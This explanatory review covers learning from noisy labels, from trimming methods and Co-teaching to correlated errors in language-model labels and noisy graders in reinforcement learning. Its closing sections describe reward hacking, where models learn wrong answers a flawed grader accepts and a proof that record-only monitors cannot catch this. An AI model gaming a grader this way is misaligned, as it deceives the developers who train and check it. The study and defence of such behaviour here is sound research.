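Counting annotators instead of labels works much better if the user knows who labelled what. The user can put each annotator's 100 labels in a separate group and train one classifier on each of the ten groups. An annotator who swaps the classes then affects only one vote. A prediction that wins by nine votes to one stays the same if up to three annotators have swapped the classes, and the probability that more than three do so is 1.3%. Three annotators supply 300 of the 1,000 labels, and with that many wrong labels, the bound on the overall error rate was worse than guessing.

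These votes are not very informative unless the coordinator assigned the examples to annotators at random. If each annotator labelled a separate topic, nine of the ten classifiers voting on any example would have had no training data on its topic.

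## Discarding the examples with the largest losses

Flip budgets and the 2012 method both use the number of wrong labels to prepare for the worst case. The same number can support the opposite approach, which assumes that the qn examples with the largest losses are the mislabelled ones and leaves them out. Training then minimises the trimmed loss,

min over f and S of Σ ℓᵢ for i in S,

where S can be any set of (1 − q)n examples. This is the most favourable case from the five-loss example.

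Yang and colleagues rejected this approach because it is not convex, gives no guarantee without strong assumptions about the mislabelled examples, and, in the form they considered, does not reduce to ordinary training when there is no noise. Other work from before and after 2012 answers some of these objections.

### Removing outliers from a support vector machine

Xu, Crammer and Schuurmans (2006), in *Robust Support Vector Machine Training via Convex Outlier Ablation*, gave each example an indicator η between 0 and 1 and changed its loss to

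η·max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) + 1 − η.

An η of 1 keeps the example, and an η of 0 replaces its loss with a constant 1. For a given classifier, the total loss is smallest when every example whose label the classifier contradicts is dropped. This gives the robust hinge loss, which is the ordinary hinge loss capped at 1. An input with a score of 2 and a wrong label now has a loss of 1 instead of 3, and the loss stays at 1 if the score increases.

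This loss does not use the noise rate, but a variant does. The variant removes the penalty for dropping examples and instead requires the classifier to keep at least a fraction ρ of them. Setting ρ to 1 − q gives the trimmed loss. When q is 0, the method must keep every example, so it reduces to ordinary training.

The problem is hard to solve because it is non-convex. A simple algorithm that alternates between choosing the indicators and refitting the classifier gets stuck immediately, because it drops every example that could be evidence against the current classifier. Xu and colleagues replace the products of pairs of indicators with a matrix of new variables and relax the constraint linking this matrix to the indicators. The new problem is convex, but its solution only approximates the original one, and in 2006 solvers could handle only a few hundred examples.

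In one simulation, the training set had 40 examples from two overlapping clusters and 10 distant examples with random labels. The ordinary support vector machine's error rate rose as the distant examples moved further away, while the robust versions were less affected. The best result came from keeping 80% of the examples, although only about 10% were outliers. On ten speech-recognition tasks with 100 training examples each, both robust methods were significantly better than the ordinary one on six and not significantly different on the other four.

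Xu and colleagues also noticed that the largest indicator drops below 1 once ρ falls below the true share of good examples. This might let a user estimate the realised noise fraction w from the data, but they had no proof that it works in general.

### Relabelling instead of dropping

Blanco, Japón and Puerto (2020), in *A Mathematical Programming approach to Binary Supervised Classification with Label Noise*, let the training algorithm reverse suspicious labels. With eᵢ equal to 1 for a reversed label and 0 otherwise, their basic method minimises

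(complexity penalty) + c₁ Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(1 − 2eᵢ)·f(xᵢ)) + c₂ Σ eᵢ.

This method uses the same reversed hinge loss that Bertsimas and colleagues used for flip budgets, but it chooses flips that lower the loss, whereas they chose the flips that raise it most. Each reversed label adds a penalty of c₂, so the algorithm reverses a label only when doing so lowers the loss by more than c₂. When the classifier confidently predicts the opposite label, the example adds at most c₂ to the total. The method does not use the noise rate, though a user could adjust c₂ until the share of reversed labels was close to q.

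A second version also sorts the inputs into two clusters and uses the clusters to decide which labels to reverse. Blanco and colleagues tested both versions on six small tables of data, including medical and credit records, after flipping labels at random. The following accuracies are averages over the six tables.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary support vector machine | Relabelling | Relabelling with clusters |
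|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| 20% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| 40% | 69.9% | 76.0% | 81.7% |
| 50% | 59.6% | 67.4% | 77.9% |

The last row shows a flaw in the experiment. When half the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information about which class is which, so no method could reliably reach 77.9% from the training data alone. Blanco and colleagues reported the best test accuracy over all parameter settings, which let the correct test labels influence the result. They tried 11 settings for the ordinary method, 121 for relabelling and 484 for the version with clusters. Picking the best result from more settings probably inflates the gains at 20% and 40% too.

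*Robust Optimal Classification Trees under Noisy Labels* (Blanco, Japón and Puerto, 2020) extended relabelling to decision trees in which a support vector machine makes each split.

### When trimming has a proof

One guarantee for trimming holds no matter which labels are wrong. Suppose that at most qn labels are wrong, and that some available classifier classifies every training input correctly, with a score of absolute value at least 1. Its trimmed hinge loss is zero, because S can leave out every mislabelled example. Any classifier that minimises the trimmed loss therefore also has a trimmed loss of zero, so it contradicts at most qn labels. By the argument used for flip budgets, it is wrong on at most a fraction 2q of the training inputs.

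The bound holds for correlated errors, but it is as loose as the one for flip budgets and requires finding the true minimum, which is hard in general. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) analyses a practical algorithm that fits a model, keeps the examples with the smallest losses, refits the model on those, and repeats.

The main theorem is about linear models that predict a number instead of a class. Its three important conditions are that the share of correct examples is above a certain constant, that the share the user keeps is smaller than the share of correct examples, and that every large subset of the examples contains information about all the model's parameters. Each round then at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error due to ordinary measurement noise, which does not disappear with more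 data. The wrong values can be anything, including values that depend on each other.

If the model has separate parameters for each topic, the condition on subsets rules out the example in which ten annotators each label one topic, because the 900 examples on nine of the topics contain no information about the parameters for the tenth.

Shen and Sanghavi also consider wrong values that follow their own rule, as when annotators with reversed keys label random examples. If the inputs are Gaussian and the algorithm starts close enough to one of the rules, it converges to that rule, provided the rule accounts for a larger share of the examples than the user keeps. At most one rule can meet this condition if the user keeps more than half the examples.

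The 2012 objection about guarantees is therefore partly right. Trimming can have a strong guarantee, but only under conditions on the data or the starting point. The bound for the 2012 method also needs an extra condition.

### Small losses in neural networks

Training a neural network is already a non-convex problem, so Yang and colleagues' first objection matters less here. Trimming is also useful for networks because they tend to learn shared patterns before they memorise isolated errors. Each training step combines the effects of many examples. Correct labels on similar images push the network in the same direction, while scattered errors push it in different directions and largely cancel out.

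Shen and Sanghavi observed that, early in training on CIFAR-10, the network's predictions matched the correct labels more often than the wrong ones. This happened both when 40% of labels were wrong at random and when 40% were wrong systematically.

The method in *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) relies on this order of learning. It trains two networks at once on batches of 128 examples. Each network picks the examples in the batch with the smallest losses, and the other network learns from them. This exchange is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. The share that each network discards starts at zero, because the networks have not yet memorised wrong labels, and rises steadily to q over the first ten passes through the data.

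The table gives accuracies on correctly labelled test images. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. "One other class" means that all mislabelled images of a given class have the same wrong label. The loss correction here adjusts the network's predictions using error rates estimated from the noisy data.

| Data set | Errors | Ordinary training | Loss correction | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
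| CIFAR-10 | 20%, any class | 76.3% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50%, any class | 48.9% | 59.8% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45%, one other class | 49.5% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20%, any class | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50%, any class | 25.2% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45%, one other class | 32.0% | 1.6% | 34.8% |

Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every row, but how much it helped depended on the structure of the errors. On CIFAR-100, it gained 16 percentage points when half the labels were wrong and the errors were spread over all classes, but only 3 points when 45% were wrong and the errors favoured one class. Loss correction did better than Co-teaching at 20% noise but failed when its estimated rates were badly wrong.

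Discarding somewhat more than a share q worked better than discarding exactly q. On handwritten digits with half the labels wrong, Co-teaching reached 98.6% accuracy when it discarded 62.5% of each batch, compared with 91.3% at 50% and 79.4% at 75%. One reason to discard more than q is that the number of wrong labels varies between batches. At a noise rate of 20%, a batch of 128 has about 26 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Discarding 26 examples will therefore leave some wrong labels in nearly half the batches, even if the mislabelled examples always have the largest losses. Shen and Sanghavi's theorem also requires keeping fewer examples than are correctly labelled.

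Han and colleagues assumed that the noise rate was known and left theoretical guarantees for future work.

### When the wrong labels agree with each other

Trimming has two problems in the ten-annotator case. The user discards 100 examples because q is 10%, but anywhere from 0 to 1,000 labels may be wrong. The wrong labels also may not have large losses.

The following table shows the share of wrong labels before and after a user discards 100 examples. The figures for random assignment are for the best case, in which the user discards examples with wrong labels before any with correct ones. The figures for separate topics hold if the classifier can learn each topic independently and hard examples are equally common in all of them.

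| Annotators who swap the classes | Probability | Wrong before | Wrong after, random assignment | Wrong after, separate topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 39% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Two | 19% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Three | 6% | 30% | 22% | 30% |

With random assignment, an audit of the data set at hand would solve most of the problem, because the user could discard slightly more than w instead of q. Records of who labelled what would help even more, because nearly all of a swapped annotator's labels would have large losses. The user could compare the annotators' average losses and discard that person's whole batch.

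An accurate value of w does not help when annotators label separate topics. The swapped labels on a topic form a consistent pattern, which a flexible classifier learns as easily as the correct patterns on other topics. Unusual or borderline examples then have the largest losses. If one annotator has swapped the classes, about 90 of the 100 discarded examples have correct labels, and the classifier still learns the swapped labels on that annotator's topic.

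In this case, the ordinary hinge loss is lower for a classifier that reproduces the swapped labels than for a perfect one. Discarding up to 100 examples removes this disadvantage, because both classifiers can then have a trimmed loss of zero. The choice between them depends on the complexity penalty and on how training proceeds. If the same features indicate the class on every topic, the perfect classifier may be simpler, and the swapped labels will have large losses early in training.

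### The same noise rate with different errors

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected the human labels for CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N from paid online workers. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and about 18% of their labels were wrong. Taking the majority label lowered the error rate to 9%. Wei and colleagues also made a set of "worst" labels by choosing a wrong label wherever at least one worker had given one, and 40% of these are wrong. If the three workers' errors on an image had been independent at the same average rates, 44% of images would have had at least one wrong label. The lower observed rate of 40% suggests that errors clustered on difficult images.

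For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, and 40% of the labels were wrong. Most classes had only a few common wrong labels. For example, about 20% of snake and worm images had the other animal's label. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so discarding rare labels within these classes would tend to remove the correct ones.

*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of label error at a nominal rate of 40%. Its methods keep every example but limit the influence of labels to which the network gives a low probability, which is a softer form of trimming. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, −ln(u), where u is the probability the network gives to the supplied label. The size of its slope, 1/u, grows without limit as u approaches zero. The paper's loss is −ln(u + a), where a is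 a positive constant, and the size of its slope, 1/(u + a), never exceeds 1/a.

The noise rate can guide the choice of a. The ratio of the steepest to the shallowest slope is (1 + a)/a. Wang and colleagues prove that the errors do not change which classifier is best if, for every input, this ratio is at most the probability of the correct label divided by the probability of the most likely wrong one. Such an a exists only if the correct label is always the most likely one, which is not the case on a swapped topic.

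The table compares ordinary training, generalised cross-entropy (an older loss that also reduces the influence of unlikely labels), and a combination that includes the new loss.

| Data set | Errors | Ordinary | Generalised cross-entropy | Combination with new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 58.5% | 83.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-dependent | 73.7% | 69.1% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature-dependent | 57.3% | 82.8% | 86.9% |
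| CIFAR-10 | Human, "worst" labels | 62.0% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 38.0% | 58.0% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Class-dependent | 41.5% | 41.9% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature-dependent | 41.7% | 56.8% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Human | 49.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% |

Results with random flips were a poor guide to results with human errors. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-100, generalised cross-entropy gained 20 percentage points with random flips but less than one point with human errors. The combination gained 27 points with random flips and 8 with human errors. The class-dependent figures for CIFAR-10 are harder to compare, because the usual version of that test changes labels in only some classes and so the overall noise rate is below 40%.

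Selecting examples by their losses can still work well with human errors. DivideMix uses the losses to separate examples whose labels are likely correct from those whose labels are likely wrong, then treats the second group as unlabelled images. Wang and colleagues report that it reached 92.6% accuracy with the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels and 71.1% on CIFAR-100N. These are the best results from any point in training, so they are not directly comparable with the figures in the table, which are from the end of training.

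In the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, this kind of selection did not work against some of the errors that classifiers made on degraded images. The table gives accuracies for networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images whose labels came either from fallible classifiers or from classifiers that saw degraded images.

| Source of errors | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
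| Fallible classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Fallible classifiers | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Fallible classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

At noise rates of 10% to 20%, the source of the errors made little difference. Near 50%, Co-teaching did slightly better than ordinary training when the errors came from fallible classifiers, but about 16 points worse when they came from degraded images. DivideMix did worse than ordinary training even at 10% noise, so its low scores may partly reflect how Islam and colleagues set it up.

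Their explanation is that a wrong label can look plausible for a degraded image and so have a small loss. This cannot be the whole reason, because Co-teaching also failed when the networks trained on clean images. Their finding that the degraded images drew labels towards a single class fits better. With pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. When this many errors are of the same kind, they form a pattern that a network can learn early, as it would with a swapped topic.

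These comparisons all use images. Islam and colleagues also made noisy labels for Adult, a table of census records, but did not test the training methods on it. Blanco and colleagues' experiments on tables flipped labels only at random.

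## Training on labels and grades produced by language models

Language models now supply many of the labels that people used to write. One model often labels a whole data set, so a systematic mistake can affect every part of the data. Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes.

### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards. One, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions.

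| Leaderboard | Average pair | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 22% of the Helm questions wrong, and chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

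This measure suits questions with several wrong options. In binary classification there is only one wrong label, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The important quantity is then how often they are wrong on the same examples, which the measure leaves out.

A third data set comes closer to showing this. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between two models' deviations from the human rating was about 0.65. At that correlation, 20 models would provide only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. But some of the correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd human rating makes every model deviate in the same direction.

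### Why accurate models agree more

Kim and colleagues used a regression to identify which pairs of models agree most often when both are wrong. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised agreement by 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 8. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for these factors. For two Helm models from different companies, the regression predicts an agreement rate of 60% if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

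The regression does not explain why. Kim and colleagues point to research suggesting that different models represent text internally in similar ways. Another possible reason is that accurate models get few easy questions wrong, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistaken answer key. If the key is mistaken, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the same right answer. Some of the measured correlation would then come from errors in the key rather than in the models.

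### A vote among 15 models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one model got wrong may inflate this figure, because a single model always agrees with itself.

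A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost 10 percentage points better than the average model, so it would help a user who didn't know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. They also tested only an equal vote, and giving more weight to better models might have worked better.

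Still, the vote improved accuracy far less than it would have if the models' errors had been independent. A majority of 15 independent models with the same individual accuracies would have been correct on about 98% of questions. The actual vote was correct on 84.3%, about what three independent models of average accuracy would achieve.

The overlap is also clear from the 95 questions that all 15 models got right, since independent errors would have produced about three. All 15 failed on five questions, which would almost never happen with independent errors. Some of the shared failures had an obvious cause. Of the ten hardest questions, two depended on a document missing from the prompt, one concerned a court ruling too recent for the models' training data, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

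### What an audit of one labelling model leaves out

Suppose an audit of 200 labels from one model finds 20 wrong. This gives a good estimate of w, the realised noise fraction, but the same result could come from a model that makes scattered mistakes on every topic or from one that gets a single topic entirely wrong. Sorting the 20 errors by topic would easily distinguish the two. A pattern is harder to find when the errors share a feature that nobody recorded, such as sarcasm or an unusual abbreviation. The error rate can also change when the same model labels new data with a different mix of topics.

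Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, likewise argue that a single agreement score hides different kinds of error. For labels on an ordered scale, they separate errors of one step from errors of two or more. They also use extra human annotators to estimate how much of the error comes from ambiguity in the task. Replacing the labelling model is unlikely to remove these errors.

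To measure how much several models' errors overlap, an auditor needs trusted labels for examples that all the models have labelled. Auditing each model separately is not enough. The following table shows why the overlap matters. In both cases there are two classes and each model gets 10% of labels wrong. In the last column, every model mislabels the same 5% of examples, and the other errors are independent.

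| Models voting | Wrong after the vote, independent errors | Wrong after the vote, 5% shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

An audit of any one model would give the same result in both cases. When the models share errors, voting removes the scattered mistakes but cannot bring the error rate below 5%. The correlation between two models' errors is 0.47, so by the design effect, any number of such models is equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

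Keeping only the examples on which all the models agree can make the labels less accurate. With 15 models and shared errors, the models agree on 47% of the examples, and 10.6% of those labels are wrong, slightly more than for a single model. The filter removes many correctly labelled examples because one model made a chance error, but it keeps every example that all the models mislabel.

### Classifiers trained on model-made labels

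Errors by language models also differ from simulated ones. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on SemEval, a data set about semantic relationships, with about half the labels wrong in both cases. The simulated errors were random flips spread evenly over the classes, while the language models' errors followed relationships between classes and looked similar for all three models tested. The paper also proposes correcting suspicious labels by using the labels of similar texts, which improved a classifier's performance by about 7% on average. This method would be less useful if a model mislabelled a whole topic, because the similar texts would have wrong labels too.

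In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured how much the structure of the errors matters. They trained Laya, a model that reads a message and chooses among named options, such as which department should handle a complaint. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples, then answered each one without seeing the intended label. They kept only the examples where its answer matched the label. They note that this check cannot remove mistakes that the model makes both times.

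They then changed some of the labels. In some runs, they replaced the right option with a random wrong one, and in another, with the wrong option that clean versions of Laya most often confused with it. The table gives accuracies on 1,065 test examples with unaltered labels, for Laya and for a simple classifier based on word and letter sequences.

| Altered labels | Laya | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
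| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10%, random option | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20%, random option | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 20%, most confusable option | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| 40%, random option | 78.1% | 66.4% |

At the same 20% error rate, Laya lost 7.4 percentage points with confusable errors and 3.4 with random ones. Khan and Misri estimate that the data set with confusable errors was equivalent to about 450 clean examples, and the one with random errors to about 1,100.

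These errors were structured but not correlated, because Khan and Misri decided independently for each example whether to change its label. The experiment therefore shows that which wrong option is chosen can matter a great deal even when errors are uncorrelated, but it did not test what happens when a model mislabels a whole group of similar messages.

Each Laya result with altered labels comes from a single training run. The researchers used the test examples to find the most confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference. Some evidence on how realistic such errors are comes from a model from another family, which disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In the 33 disagreements where it had a choice of options, it picked the confusable one 16 times, compared with about nine expected by chance.

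A test on hallucination detection gave less clear results. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a language model to recognise answers that the source documents do not support. They compared randomly flipped labels with two kinds of error taken from real disagreements between human annotators, all at a rate of 15%. One kind used all the dissenting labels of randomly chosen annotators, which resembles the ten-annotator example. The other used dissenting labels chosen at random. They also tried labels from a language model.

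The table gives accuracy and the F1 score, both measured against human-verified test labels. The F1 score combines the share of unsupported answers that the detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-verified | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| 15% random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |
| 15% from dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| 15% randomly chosen dissenting labels | 0.632 | 68.4% |
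| Language model | 0.643 | 70.1% |

Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that errors tied to particular examples hinder detection significantly, unlike random ones, but in their results section they report no significant difference between the two. The F1 scores support the results section, but the structured errors lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, while random flips did not lower it. These differences in accuracy may partly reflect where the detector's threshold fell, since it was set to maximise F1. The language model's labels are also hard to compare with the others, because the paper gives 15% as the noise rate for every set but also reports that these labels were only 74.9% accurate.

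Model-made labels had a much larger effect when Chen and colleagues used them for testing. In testing, a detector's mistakes count as correct if the labels contain the same mistakes. One detector used the same prompt that had produced the labels, with three examples added. Its accuracy was 93.0% against the model-made labels and 73.8% against the human-verified ones.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when one language model judges others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

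### Grades as rewards

Developers also use such judgements to train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question and an automatic grader accepts or rejects each one. Training then makes answers like the accepted ones more likely, so a wrong grade has much the same role as a wrong label. The grader may be another language model or a program that runs tests.

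Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when the grader makes mistakes at fixed rates. Their result depends on

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

These shares are the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. J is also the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. J is positive exactly when the grader's two error rates sum to less than one, which is the usual condition for class-conditional noise.

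The analysis covers a popular training method called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question and divides the difference by the standard deviation σ. Right answers therefore score J/σ higher than wrong ones on average. If b is the probability of a wrong answer, then in the simplest version of the model it changes at a rate of

−η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)²,

where η sets the speed of training. When J is positive, b falls towards zero. When J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and when J is negative, the model gets worse. Among graders with a positive J, mistakes change how fast the model improves but not where it ends up.

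Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on about 10,000 Python problems. They graded each answer with a set of tests and then flipped grades independently at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 13% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
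| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The experiment ended after two passes through the data, with the noisy runs still behind, so it does not show that noisy grades eventually lead to the same result as clean ones.

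The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because the equation also includes σ. When 87% of answers are wrong, a grader that rejects most right answers gives nearly every answer a reward of zero, so σ is small and training moves more than twice as fast as with a grader that accepts most wrong answers. Rad and colleagues instead cite the speeds their theory predicts late in training, but those speeds favour the grader that never rejects a right answer, which did worse here.

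### When training finds the grader's mistakes

The analysis assumes that every wrong answer to a question has the same chance of being accepted, but real graders tend to accept some kinds of wrong answer more often than others. For example, a set of tests may accept any program that handles a few common cases, and training can then make the model more likely to write such programs.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this with a grader that accepts every right answer and some kinds of wrong answer. They call an accepted wrong answer a hack. The grader never changes, but the model being trained can produce hacks more or less often.

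An example based on one from Moya and colleagues shows that correctness can fall even while J is positive. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the model gives the right one 20% of the time, a hack 60% of the time and an answer that the grader rejects 20% of the time. The grader accepts the right answer and three quarters of the wrong ones, so J is 0.25. Training adjusts a separate score for each answer. The right answer and the hack earn the same reward, but the hack's score rises faster because the model gives it three times as often. The probabilities must add up to one, so the hack's gain comes partly from the right answer. In Moya and colleagues' equations, the probability of acceptance initially rises at a rate of 0.042, while the probability of the right answer falls at a rate of 0.002.

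More generally, let a be the probability of acceptance and h the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The probability of a right answer is a(1 − h), and it changes at a rate of

(1 − h) × (rate of change of a) − a × (rate of change of h).

Reward rises while correctness falls whenever the second term is larger than the first.

Moya and colleagues identify two causes of growth in h. First, hacks influence training more as they become more common, so growth in h can lead to further growth. Second, a change that helps the model avoid rejection may favour hacks over right answers. For instance, if the grader checks only the last two digits of a number, a model can pass by getting only those digits right. Such a change can also favour right answers over hacks, which limits the growth of h.

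Whether training improves correctness can depend on how common hacks are at the start. In one simulation, both reward and correctness improved when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, so an early check would have been misleading. At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to a set of rules. The grader checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the others were wrong, so copying the hint always earned a reward. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the grader would accept and 40% answers that it would reject. After reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right.

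These figures show that a grader's error rate can rise sharply without any change to the grader. If the model initially gave answers in the same proportions as the mixture, 30% of the grades were wrong at the start. By the end, 97% were wrong. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 43% to 99.4%, and J, though still positive, fell from 0.57 to 0.006.

Treating the noise rate as fixed is therefore wrong here. In ordinary classification, training does not change the labels, so an audit of the data set remains valid however long training lasts. With a grader, each training step changes which answers the grader receives next, so a correction based on the initial error rate, like the one in robust DPO, would soon be out of date. Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift during training, and leave a full investigation to future work.

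### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, detect the problem from the training data, even with a record of every prompt, answer, grade and change to the model.

The proof compares two training runs that use the same grader, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. Both runs start with the same model. If they also make the same random choices, they produce the same answers, receive the same grades and make the same updates, so by induction their records are identical at every step. A monitor that sees only the record must therefore flag both runs, raising a false alarm in the first, or flag neither, missing the hacks in the second.

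Even if we know that some accepted answers are hacks, for any accepted answer there is a situation consistent with the record in which a monitor misjudges it at least half the time. No adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing right answers, because two situations with the same record can swap which accepted answers are right and which are hacks.

These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible definition of a right answer, but detection can still succeed when a developer knows something about right answers that is not in the record. For example, a developer who knows that a correct program must handle negative numbers can look for accepted programs that do not.

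### Using audits during training

Audits can supply this outside information. In Moya and colleagues' method, an auditor checks some of the accepted answers to see whether they are correct. The method then calculates which change to the model would most reduce the probability of the hacks the auditor found. Making that change directly might also make correct answers less likely.

To prevent this, the method removes the part of the change that would affect the overall acceptance probability. Every accepted answer is either right or a hack, so if acceptance stays the same, any reduction in hacks means an equal increase in right answers. The method adds this correction to the ordinary training step, which still raises acceptance.

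The guarantee requires audits that cover every hack the model might produce and a correction strong enough to outweigh the reward for hacking. If λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on hacks, and D is the greatest pressure towards hacks during training, then the share of hacks among accepted answers at time t is at most

h₀e^(−λκt) + [D/(4λκ)](1 − e^(−λκt)),

where h₀ is the initial share. The effect of the initial share fades, but continued pressure can sustain some hacking. A stronger or more effective correction lowers that limit.

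Partial audits can be enough. If the auditor checks each accepted answer with a known probability, the method can give each hack found more weight to make up for those in unchecked answers. With a probability of one quarter, each hack found counts four times. The correction is right on average but becomes unreliable if audits are too rare.

In the experiment with digits, auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers from 2.2% without audits to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. Auditing a quarter still requires many audits, because the grader accepts nearly every answer by the end of training. The task was also artificial, with a single kind of hack that the researchers had planted.

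The audits must also continue throughout training, since a correction that works at one stage may fail once the model's answers change. The theory assumes that the audits are right. A second language model could do them more cheaply, but if it made the same mistakes as the grader, it would approve the same hacks.
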